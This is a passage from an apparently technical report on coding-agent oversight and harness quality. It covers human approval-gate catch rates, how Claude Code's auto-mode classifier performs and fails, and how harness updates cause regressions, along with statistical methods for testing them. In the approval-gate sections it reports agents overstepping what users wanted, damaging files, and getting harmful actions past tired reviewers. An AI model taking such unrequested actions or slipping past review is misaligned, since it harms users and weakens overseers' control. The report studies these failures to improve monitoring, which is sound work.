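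Supervision can also hide differences in how much help agents need to succeed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites results from READY, in which two systems were only 0.3 points apart in accuracy when they worked alone. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%. Reporting only the 76% would make them look equally good, although the first needed about a third more human review.

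### What an approval rate leaves out

Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. To measure how often users catch harmful requests, a tester needs to include requests already known to be harmful.

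Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid testers, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. With the agent in the example, a 13.6% refusal rate would leave harm in 1.7% of runs, and a 5% rate would leave it in 1.9%, almost the same as having no reviewer.

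The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been hasty from the start. Anthropic was also using the result to justify a change to its product.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, found much higher catch rates, which also depended on what the prompt displayed. Each of their 80 volunteers used one of four interfaces and judged six harmful and six harmless requests. The last column applies the results to an agent that proposes a harmful action in 2% of runs.

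| What the reviewer sees | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | Harm rate at 2% proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 1.10% |
| Exact tool arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 0.87% |
| Arguments, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 0.65% |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 0.48% |

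A redesigned prompt could therefore more than halve the harm rate with the same agent and the same people. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information, and the further gain from rearranging that information could be due to chance.

These catch rates are probably higher than they would be in everyday use, because half the requests were harmful and the volunteers had no other task than reviewing them. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. In one experiment in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), individual annotators missed more than half of the targets when these made up 10% of the images. Labelling images differs from approving commands, but harmful requests are likely to make up much less than 10% of everyday requests.

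Some approval prompts give even an attentive person little information for judging the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

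### How approval changes with experience

People give agents more freedom as they get used to them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's data on Claude Code. New users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with roughly 750 sessions. Interruptions also rise, from about 5% of work steps to about 9%, which Anthropic interprets as a change of strategy. A user who never answers an approval prompt may still prevent harm by stopping the agent, so a log of approvals alone would omit part of the supervision.

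Surveys suggest that many people don't read permission requests closely. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about these requests. They found that 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. People may not notice or admit their own lapses, so the true figures could be worse.

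Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't necessarily review its actions as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the share was 61%. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, so an approval gate may offer the least protection when the agent has the most autonomy.

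Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, analysed behaviour rather than self-reports, though they studied the review of finished code. They followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of pull requests (proposed code changes) from coding agents. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of reviews to 42.4% in the latest, and comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The approval rate for human-written changes in the same repositories fell over the same period.

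Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than growing, justified trust, partly because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. But reviewers who find fewer faults would also comment less, which weakens that evidence. Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality directly, so they can't rule out that the agents improved.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking it, can persist even when people actively supervise the system. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 participants supervise a coding agent that sometimes introduced defects. Participants readily identified faulty work when a check visibly failed. When nothing signalled the defect, they often missed it and remained confident, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor substitute for measuring the share of defects they catch.

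### When a classifier takes over

In auto mode, now the usual default in Claude Code, a classifier replaces most permission prompts. According to Anthropic, file reads, searches and edits inside the project run unchecked. Shell commands, web requests, external tools and changes outside the project go to the classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the harness prompts the person.

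In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers stopped 6 that it had allowed. Its block rate stayed flat as sessions grew longer. On his blog, Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through.

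The classifier did less well on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, missing 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later, so they exclude harm that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

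For the agent that proposes harm in 2% of runs, a 17% miss rate would leave harm in 0.34%. That is much better than the roughly 1.7% left by testers who catch 13.6%, but worse than the 0.2% left by a reviewer who catches 90%. Anthropic calls the switch "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully. Whether the new default makes a team's agent safer or more dangerous therefore depends on how well the team was already reviewing its actions.

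Evidence from real use favours auto mode but is less reliable, because users were not randomly assigned to a mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

A team's record can also unintentionally mix several kinds of supervision. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Nearly half of active command-line users have written rules that let some shell commands skip the approval prompt, and a rule that covers every Python command allows almost anything. Auto mode suspends such broad rules, but they apply again when the user returns to manual approval, so the commands they cover can then run without a person or the classifier checking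 them.

### Batched requests and partial gates

When someone approves a plan, one decision covers many actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests, which suggests that they read plans more closely. But they may also reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch harm. A plan also rarely specifies every command, and an agent can depart from it after approval.

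Users can also batch decisions by setting rules beforehand. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. People who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of the seven. The rate was about 20 percentage points lower among those who first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and private data.

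The rules themselves allowed few unrequested actions. Participants set 81% of the rules to "ask", and a person approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions at the time they went ahead. Yan doesn't establish why this group approved so readily. All the late recruits were put in this group, which weakens the comparison, although most participants were assigned at random.

Yan also tested a gate that asked the person about only some actions. A model approved eight of the 18 actions and sent the other ten to the person, including all seven unrequested ones. Participants blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, no better than those who answered all 18 prompts. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, and some participants may have assumed that the model had already checked the requests.

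In a longer session, having the reviewer check fewer actions could improve safety. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion by modelling a reviewer who tires. Suppose 20 of 1,000 actions are harmful. If the reviewer sees only the 100 rated riskiest, which include 15 of the harmful ones, and is alert enough to stop 80% of those, 8 harmful actions go through, 3 that the reviewer misses and 5 that are never reviewed. If the reviewer sees all 1,000, tires and stops only 40% of the harmful ones, 12 go through.

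An approval gate that covers only some actions also misses harm that builds up over several steps. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. If only sending needs permission, the reviewer sees an approved recipient and an ordinary file name, but not the copying step that made sending the file forbidden.

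Suppose an agent proposes harmful actions at a rate *p*, the approver refuses a share *c* of those it reviews, and tools that require approval account for a share *g* of them. The harm rate is then *p*(1 − *gc*). With *p* = 2%, *c* = 80% and *g* = 70%, it is 0.88%, more than twice the 0.4% rate if every tool required approval. A team that exempts a tool from approval should therefore check how many of the approver's past refusals involved that tool.

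### Separating the agent's record from the pair's

To estimate what the agent would do alone, a team needs four kinds of data.

| Data | What to log | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | Every action the agent requested, including those approved automatically | Keeping only the actions that ran |
| Refusals | What the person stopped, and why | Counting a refusal on grounds of taste as prevented harm |
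| Corrections | Commands the person edited, advice given and steps taken over | Crediting the agent with a success the person rescued |
| Later-discovered misses | Harm that the person had approved | Assuming that unreported harm didn't happen |

Let *N* be the number of runs, *R* the runs in which the person stopped or corrected a harmful action, and *M* the runs in which one went through. If each run has at most one harmful proposal:

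agent's proposal rate = (*R* + *M*)/*N*

pair's harm rate = *M*/*N*

reviewer's catch rate = *R*/(*R* + *M*)

If the reviewer refuses 16 dangerous requests and misses 4 in 1,000 runs, the agent's rate of dangerous requests is 2%, the rate at which they get past the reviewer is 0.4%, and the reviewer's catch rate is 80%. If the team discovers only two of the four misses, it will calculate 1.8%, 0.2% and 89%, so both the reviewer and the agent-reviewer pair will look better than they are. Checking a random sample of approved actions would help. So would planting harmless imitations of dangerous requests, as Anthropic did, provided they resemble what the agent really proposes. If reviewers catch 80% of the planted requests and 16 real ones, the agent probably made about 20 dangerous requests.

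To interpret the pass rate, the team also has to know how much of the work the person did. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) defines intervention intensity as the number of human steps divided by the number of agent steps, and the handback rate as how often the agent resumes after a person steps in. A run that needed human steps to succeed counts as a success for the person and agent together, but not as an unaided success for the agent.

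Even complete logs give only an estimate of how an agent would behave unsupervised, because a refusal changes what the agent does next. Codex also puts its approval settings into the prompt, so removing the approval step may change what the model proposes. Many teams don't have these logs. Only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they log or audit agent actions.

### When the pair's result is enough

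One can object that this separation is unnecessary as long as the approval gate stays in place. A customer whose refund passes through an agent and a clerk cares whether the refund is right, not which of them prevented a mistake. If the agent and clerk together cause harm in 0.4% of runs, that is the rate the customer faces.

The objection holds if supervision stays the same in practice, meaning that reviewers are as attentive as before, see the same information and handle a similar number and mix of requests. A team can confirm this by continuing to measure the catch rate and the harm that gets through. The pair's record is then more useful than the agent's, because it describes the system people use.

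Those conditions can fail without any change to the settings. If the team gives the same reviewer ten times as many runs and the catch rate falls from 80% to 40%, the pair's harm rate triples from 0.4% to 1.2%. The harm rate can also stay the same when the agent gets worse. If an update doubles harmful proposals to 4% and the reviewer responds by catching 90%, the harm rate is still 0.4%, but the reviewer now has to stop 36 harmful actions in 1,000 runs instead of 16. Without a record of refusals, the team would find out that the agent had got worse only when the reviewer was tired, absent or replaced.

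## What happens to quality as a harness is updated release after release?

Most of the experiments so far changed one part of an agent and kept the rest fixed. Users rarely get changes one at a time. A single update can alter the prompt, the tools and the context handling together, and the next may arrive within days. Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested a series of 35 releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent, with the same model. Anthropic has also described how three changes to Claude Code made it worse for some users in the spring of 2026.

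### How often harnesses change

Ben Sghaier and colleagues counted the releases of five coding agents and two ordinary developer tools, VS Code and GitHub CLI, between March 2025 and February 2026.

| Software | Releases per week | Commits per release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 18.0 | 13.3 |
| Codex | 12.4 | 7.4 |
| Gemini CLI | 10.3 | 14.3 |
| Qwen Code | 10.0 | 13.8 |
| OpenHands CLI | 1.5 | 13.4 |
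| VS Code | 0.8 | 421.4 |
| GitHub CLI | 0.6 | 52.2 |

These figures probably overstate how often an ordinary user's agent changes. Qwen Code had 288 releases in 201 days, but only about 44 were stable releases rather than nightly or other test builds. That is one stable release every four or five days, still about twice VS Code's rate. Most command-line coding agents update themselves or prompt the user to update. If the team in the first section had used an agent that updated on that schedule and had taken a month to collect its 200 runs, those runs would span six or seven versions of the harness.

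Qwen Code's developers had more than 300 automated tests to check that the software still worked after each change, for example that a tool returned the right output. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found no tests among them that ran the agent on representative coding tasks or set a limit on its token use, probably because such tests cost too much to run that often.

### Thirty-five releases with one model

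For the main experiment, the researchers hosted Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct on their own server so that no provider could change the model without notice. They ran each release twice on the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with ten minutes per attempt, for a total of 3,500 attempts. Twenty of the tasks would take an engineer less than 15 minutes, 25 would take 15 minutes to an hour, and five would take longer.

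The pass rate averaged 30.5% and ranged from 23% to 39%. One of the earliest releases, v0.0.14, had the highest rate. Later releases did slightly better on the whole, but the correlation between release order and pass rate was weak and not statistically significant (Spearman's ρ = 0.21, *p* = 0.23). With only 35 releases, the 95% interval for the correlation is wide, from about −0.15 to 0.51, so the agent may have improved moderately without the test detecting it.

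Token use rose across releases (ρ = 0.74, *p* < 0.0001). The first nine releases averaged about 391,000 tokens per task and the latest about 668,000, an increase of 71%. At the average pass rate, that is an increase from about 1.3 million to 2.2 million tokens per solved task.

Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute the increase to an opening prompt that grew by about 8% and to 18% more turns per task. Each turn resends the history, so extra turns raise total token use more than proportionally. But even if token use grew with the square of the number of turns, these two changes would multiply it by only about 1.5 (1.08 × 1.18²). Something else, such as longer tool outputs, probably contributed.

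One of the sharpest increases in token use came between v0.1.4 and v0.1.5, which were released a day apart. Tokens per task rose 52%, from 216,600 to 329,900, and tool calls per task rose from 7.3 to 10.6, while the pass rate stayed at 26%. Two of the six code changes in v0.1.5 directly affected how the agent worked. One rewrote the file-search tools, and the other changed how the harness formats tool outputs for the model. Both passed every automated check. Nobody tested the two separately, so their individual effects are unknown.

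The experiment excluded v0.0.11 because a bug in that release severely restricted the agent's tools. Excluding it makes sense in a study of gradual change, but it also leaves out what may have been the most damaging update in the series. A user who installed it would have had a much less capable agent until the next release.

### Are the swings in pass rate real?

Ben Sghaier and colleagues conclude that the swings came from the harness, not chance. They cite the 87.7% agreement in task outcomes between the two runs of each release, and a statistical test that showed no significant difference between first and second runs. But that test only detects whether one set of runs does consistently better than the other, so two sets of very noisy runs would also pass it. The agreement rate is more useful because we can use it to estimate how far apart 35 equally good releases would score.

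If a task has probability *p* of passing, two independent runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The runs disagreed in 12.3% of cases, close to the flip rates between reruns in other experiments, so *p*(1 − *p*) averages 0.123/2 = 0.0615. Each release's pass rate is the average of 100 outcomes (50 tasks, two runs each). The standard deviation due to chance is therefore:

√(0.0615/100) ≈ 0.025, or 2.5 points

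Among 35 values drawn from the same normal distribution, the highest and lowest are on average 4.2 standard deviations apart. With a standard deviation of 2.5 points, chance alone would produce a spread of about 10 points. The actual spread was 16 points, or about 6.5 standard deviations, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

The releases probably did differ, but by less than the observed 16-point spread. That spread among 35 releases corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.8 points. Removing the chance component of 2.5 points leaves a standard deviation of √(3.8² − 2.5²) ≈ 2.9 points for lasting differences between releases. This estimate is rough because it depends entirely on the best and worst releases.

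The calculation assumes that all outcomes are independent and that the disagreement rate is about the same for every release. The first assumption is weaker. If the server was busy while one release ran, both of its runs could have lost tasks to the ten-minute limit. The two runs would then agree with each other, and the release would look worse than it was. Such differences would widen the spread even if the harness had not changed.

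Individual updates are harder to judge than the whole series. The difference between the scores of two equally good releases has a standard deviation of √2 × 2.5 ≈ 3.5 points, so even if quality never changed, the largest rise across 34 successive updates would be about 7 points. The largest rise that Ben Sghaier and colleagues report is also 7 points, from 27% in v0.5.0 to 34% in v0.5.1. They suggest that a five-line correction to the default sampling settings may have helped, which is plausible, but chance alone could account for the rise.

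Their figures also conflict in places. They give v0.5.0 a pass rate of 27% in one passage and 32.5% in another, and they give v0.4.1 a rate of 39.4%, which is above the stated maximum. The drop from v0.4.1 to v0.5.0 is therefore either 12 points, which would be hard to explain by chance, or 7 points, which could be chance. They put the token increase in v0.1.5 at 139% at one point, but the reported token counts support 52%.

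### Which parts of a harness are risky to change?

To find the source of the trouble, Ben Sghaier and colleagues divided the harness into ten components and correlated the kinds of code changes each received with changes in pass rate, token use and tool calls. They name the model connection and context management as the riskiest components, and extensibility and security as the safest.

| Component | What it does | Main reported link |
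|---|---|---|
| Model connection | Formats requests to the model and reads its responses | Pass rate tended to fall after releases that mostly added code here (ρ = −0.34) |
| Context management | Keeps, shortens and assembles the conversation | Token use tended to be higher when developers mostly added code here (ρ = −0.35 with efficiency) |
| Extensibility | Supports plugins, skills and external tools | Token use tended to be lower with more bug fixes here (ρ = 0.38 with efficiency) |
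| Security | Controls permissions and the sandbox | Token use tended to fall when fixes made up more of the changes (ρ = 0.35 with efficiency) |

The evidence for this ranking is weak. Nine measures of code change, ten components and three outcomes give up to 270 correlations in each of two analyses. At the usual threshold, about 13 of 270 unrelated pairs would look significant by chance, and the two analyses report only five and six significant correlations. Ben Sghaier and colleagues say that they corrected for multiple comparisons, but the *p*-values they report for these correlations match uncorrected ones for 35 releases. None of the correlations would remain significant after correcting for that many tests. The correlation between the model connection and pass rate also shrinks to −0.22 after they control for release size, which gives a *p*-value of about 0.2 with 35 releases.

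Those two components still deserve care because everything the model receives passes through them, so a small error can affect every step of a run. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (2026) examined 3,864 bugs in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI and found that errors in programming interfaces and integration were the largest group, at 21.4%, ahead of configuration and setup at 15.9%. The interface and integration group covers more than the model connection, though, and a component can have many bugs simply because developers change it often.

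Security changes can introduce faults. Fitch, a developer, traced a fault in Codex to a security measure that OpenAI first shipped on October 1, 2025. The measure changed the environment variables (settings that programs inherit) for commands the agent ran, so those commands could behave differently from the same commands in the user's own shell. The fault produced no obvious error message and appeared only in release builds on certain machines. By his account, he reported the cause on January 8, 2026, more than three months after the measure first shipped.

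### Three changes to Claude Code

In April 2026, after weeks of complaints, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problems to three changes in the software around the model. The changes affected Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but not developers who called the models directly through Anthropic's API.

| In effect in 2026 | What changed | Models affected | Effect reported by Anthropic |
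|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 to April 7 | Default reasoning effort went from high to medium | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | "Slightly lower intelligence" in internal tests, with much shorter waits |
| March 26 to April 10 | A bug repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices, with no score given |
| April 16 to April 20 | The system prompt told the model to be brief | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | A 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus models |

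Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium because the model sometimes reasoned for so long at high effort that the interface seemed frozen. Its tests had detected a small loss of quality, which it knowingly accepted. Users could set the effort back to high, and Anthropic added several notices to remind them, but most stayed at medium. After further complaints, Anthropic restored high as the default for these models, and it now sets the default even higher for Opus 4.7.

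The second change was meant to reduce the processing needed to resume an old session. Anthropic's servers cache recently processed text so that they don't have to process the whole conversation again at every request. The cached copy expires after an hour without activity, so the servers have to process the whole next request. The harness was supposed to shorten that request by deleting old reasoning once, then go back to keeping the full history.

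Instead it kept deleting earlier reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the most recent block. The agent could still see its past actions but not its reasons for them. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the agent lost even the reasoning from its current work. The deletions also stopped the cache from working, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

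This bug got past human and automated code reviews, automated tests and everyday use inside the company. It appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One changed how reasoning was displayed and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic's staff missed it even when they tested public builds. Finding the cause took more than a week.

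Willison (2026) estimates that he does more of his prompting in idle sessions than in new ones, though Anthropic calls idle sessions a corner case. He had eleven of them open when he wrote. An ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the bug, because an agent in a benchmark never waits an hour for its user. Even a test with a realistic mix of sessions might have missed it. If one session in ten had been idle, and success in those sessions had fallen from 90% to 60%, the overall pass rate would have fallen by only 3 points, less than the usual chance difference between two releases in the Qwen Code experiment.

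The third change came with the release of Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. A new line in the system prompt limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality. During the later investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of those evaluations showed the 3% drop.

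The 3% figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation, say how many times it ran it, or specify whether 3% means percentage points. The worst result from a broad set of evaluations also tends to exaggerate the true effect. Removing the line was still a reasonable precaution, because it had little downside and the complaints were real.

Anthropic promised to have more staff use the same build as customers, and to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every system prompt change. It also promised a longer trial and a gradual release for any change that might reduce quality. That last promise would have applied to the lower default effort, where the tests had worked but users weighed the result differently.

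### Why the model seemed to be at fault

According to Ben Sghaier and colleagues, users who notice that an agent has become worse after an update usually blame the model. An agent that forgets its reasons, repeats itself or edits carelessly looks like one with a weaker model. Most users also know which model they selected, but not which version of the harness is running or what its latest update changed.

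The timing of changes can also mislead users. Anthropic added the brevity instruction on the day it released Opus 4.7, so a user who switched that day got both a new model and a new prompt. The two earlier changes overlapped from March 26 to April 7 and affected different groups of users. Anthropic reports that the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, and that the first complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

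Users can also correctly notice a problem but misidentify its cause. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) analyzed 6,852 Claude Code sessions and reported that the agent read 6.6 files per edit in early February but 2.0 in mid-March. It linked the decline to an update that hid the model's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that the update changed only what users saw, not the reasoning itself.

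Anthropic's three changes don't fully account for these data either. Files read per edit had already dropped to 2.8 in the week of February 16, more than two weeks before the first change. Opus 4.6 had arrived in Claude Code that month, so the model may have been partly responsible. The user also went from running one to three sessions at a time in February to running between five and ten or more in March. Claude itself wrote the analysis from logs that outsiders can't check, and the user had lost most of the January sessions that would have made the best baseline.

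*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes an investigation by OpenAI's Codex team into reports that Codex was getting worse. The team found no large fault and attributed the reports to several smaller problems and to gradual shifts in behaviour, some of which new features such as compaction had encouraged. The fault that Fitch later reported was still present when the investigation ended, which shows that a harness problem can persist even through a deliberate search.

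Bug reports give a rough idea of how often the model is responsible for problems. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* attributes only about 10% of the bugs it covers to the model's reasoning or behaviour. The model's share of quality problems could be higher, because people are more likely to report a crash or a failed login than a slightly worse solution.

The boundary between harness and model isn't always clear to users. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping* (2026) relays complaints that Claude Code passes parts of a job to the smaller Haiku model more often than users expect, and that this shows up only in the detailed logs. If so, a harness update could change which model does the work while the user's chosen model stays the same. InfoQ also cites a user who found the brevity instructions still in the prompt after Anthropic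 said it had removed them.

A single operating record can also combine runs from before and after changes like these. Suppose a team used Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and default settings throughout March and April 2026. Its runs would have had high effort until March 4, medium effort until April 7 and high effort again after that. Some sessions between March 26 and April 10 would have lost their earlier reasoning, and every session from April 16 to April 20 would have included the instruction to be brief. If the team's log listed only "Opus 4.6", all of these runs would look like evidence about one agent.

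## How can a harness change be tested before every user gets it?

Qwen Code's automated checks missed every quality regression that Ben Sghaier and colleagues documented. To catch them, a developer has to run the whole agent. Because no single test finds every kind of problem, a cautious developer tests a new version in several stages, starting with stored tasks and ending with real users.

| Stage | What it can detect | What it can miss |
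|---|---|---|
| Pin versions | Which version produced which result | Changes on servers that someone else runs |
| Run a fixed regression set | Large losses on work the agent used to do well | Small losses, and work outside the set |
| Compare old and new on the same tasks | Losses of a few points, changes in cost | Rare harms |
| Run the new version without letting it act | Crashes and changed proposals on real requests | Whatever would have followed from its actions |
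| Release to a small share of users | Effects on real work and users' reactions | Very rare harms, and harm that nobody notices |

### Pinning the versions

The team needs to pin the harness, model, effort setting, prompts and tool definitions, so that each changes only when the team decides, and to switch off automatic updates. Otherwise it can't be sure what it tested, or return to the old version if the new one is worse. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found rare cases of users recommending pinning an older release when an update made their agent worse.

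Developers can automate part of this testing. In *VeRO*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) built a system in which coding agents try to improve another agent's harness. The system saves a snapshot after every edit, so anyone can rerun or restore any earlier version.

A team can't pin every part of an agent to a fixed version. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers switched to a different model under the same name, and the operator of an MCP server can revise its tools at any time. Running the old and new versions during the same hours is therefore safer than comparing the new version with last month's results.

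### A fixed regression set

A regression set is a fixed collection of tasks that the agent already does well. Anthropic recommends a pass rate close to 100% on this set, so that a real decline stands out. Anthropic separates these tasks from capability tests, which start with a low pass rate and measure progress on hard tasks. Once the agent reliably passes a capability test, its tasks can move into the regression set.

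Anthropic suggests starting a test set with 20 to 50 tasks based on real failures, such as those in bug reports and support requests. Two experts should agree on whether an answer passes, and a reference solution should show that the task can be solved. The set also needs tasks where the agent should not take a given action, such as searching the web. If every task rewards searching, a change that makes the agent search constantly will look harmless.

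*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning the set after any change to the model, the prompts, the retrieval system or the main document collection. The tester looks for broken constraints, such as a new factual error, a weaker refusal or a leak of private data, but the new answers don't have to match the old ones word for word.

A single failed task is weak evidence that a harness change made an agent less reliable. If an agent has a 98% chance of passing each of 50 tasks, it will fail at least one in 64% of test rounds even when nothing has changed. A team that investigates only when three or more tasks fail will have a false alarm in 8% of rounds. It will detect a drop in the pass rate to 90% about 89% of the time, but a drop to 95% less than half the time.

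Grouping related tasks can make a local problem easier to see. *CASPER* (2026), which describes a method for choosing regression tests after a change, cites Ma and colleagues' argument that testers should look for regressions in groups of similar cases, called slices. A single case is too noisy, and the overall average is too coarse. For example, if an update broke all ten refund tasks in a set of 400, the overall pass rate would fall by only 2.5 points, but the refund slice would fall from about 100% to zero.

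### How many tasks a comparison needs

To detect a smaller loss, the developer can run the old and new versions on the same, larger set of tasks. Differences in difficulty then affect both versions equally, and only the tasks with different outcomes contribute to the gap. The approximate number of tasks needed is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *f* / *d*²

Here *f* is the flip rate between the two versions and *d* is the drop in pass rate the developer wants to detect, both as fractions. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a drop of size *d*. On each task, the difference between the two versions' scores is −1, 0 or 1. It is nonzero on a fraction *f* of tasks, so its variance is close to *f*.

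Liu and Han found a median flip rate of 13% between reruns on hard coding tasks. At that rate (*f* = 0.13), detecting a 5-point drop takes 7.84 × 0.13 / 0.05² ≈ 410 tasks. The other column uses 7%, which is typical of their larger, easier task set.

| Drop to detect | Tasks at a 7% flip rate | Tasks at a 13% flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 220 | 410 |
| 2 points | 1,370 | 2,550 |
| 1 point | 5,490 | 10,190 |

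A change that alters the agent's behaviour can raise the flip rate above the rate seen in reruns, so a team should recalculate *n* after a small trial. Running both versions on the same tasks still takes far fewer tasks than giving each version its own random sample, which would require about 1,100 tasks per version to detect a drop from 80% to 75%.

A team with only 82 tasks could run each task five times with each version of the harness, which also gives 410 pairs. But the result would apply only to those 82 tasks, and the change might affect other work differently.

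GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw cost Zheng and colleagues roughly $4 a run. At that price, the 5-point test costs about $3,300 and the 2-point test about $20,000, which is a lot for a developer who releases every few days.

A new version may be worse even when a comparison finds no significant difference. Suppose that, out of 410 tasks, the new version fails 30 that the old one passed and passes 20 that the old one failed. The measured drop is 2.4 points, and the 95% interval runs from a drop of 5.8 points to a gain of 0.9. If the team accepts a drop of up to 5 points, this result doesn't establish whether the change is acceptable, because the interval includes larger drops. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes three verdicts for such tests: pass, fail and inconclusive. With only pass and fail, a team could easily record this result as a pass.

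### Stopping a test early

Bhardwaj estimates that a check of 50 scenarios with 100 runs each would cost $25,000 to $75,000 for complex agents on frontier models. Testers can spend less by looking at the results as they arrive and stopping once the answer is clear.

Repeatedly checking results with an ordinary significance test is risky, because each check is another chance for a false alarm. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) simulated 2,000 leaderboard entries using data from poker-playing agents, adjusted so that no real effect existed. Stopping at the first favourable result produced a false claim in 61% of the entries, typically after only 59 hands.

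A sequential test avoids this by setting stricter limits in advance. In the sequential probability ratio test, the tester updates a single number after every run. Suppose the tester wants to tell a 90% pass rate from an 80% one. The number starts at 1, and each success multiplies it by 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89. Each failure multiplies it by 0.2/0.1 = 2, since failures are twice as likely at the lower rate. If the number reaches 18, the tester stops and concludes that the pass rate has dropped. If it falls to about 0.105, the tester stops and accepts the new version. These limits keep false alarms to about 5% and missed drops to about 10%. The tester can accept the new version after 20 successes in a row, and each failure adds about six to the number of successes needed.

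In Bhardwaj's experiments, this kind of test stopped after 22 runs, compared with 100 for a test of fixed size. But the agents passed every run, which is close to the best case. In the example above, testing an agent with a true pass rate of 90% would take about 54 runs on average, still about half as many as a fixed-size test.

Checking after every run isn't always practical, because developers often run tasks in batches. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) uses Pocock's method, which spreads the permitted false-alarm rate over a planned series of checks. With five equally spaced checks, the tester stops early only if the *p*-value at one of them is below about 0.016, rather than the usual 0.05. In *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, Holmes and Walker (2026) show how to convert any fixed-size test into one that can be checked after each observation.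 At each check, the tester calculates the probability that the full test would find a difference if the remaining data came from two equally reliable versions, and stops when that probability is high enough.

These methods save the most runs when the difference between versions is large. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of cheaper evaluation methods, notes that the savings depend on how difficult the comparison is. A sequential test can reject a badly broken release quickly, but it still needs many runs to detect a drop of one or two points.

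### Why cost can reveal a change sooner

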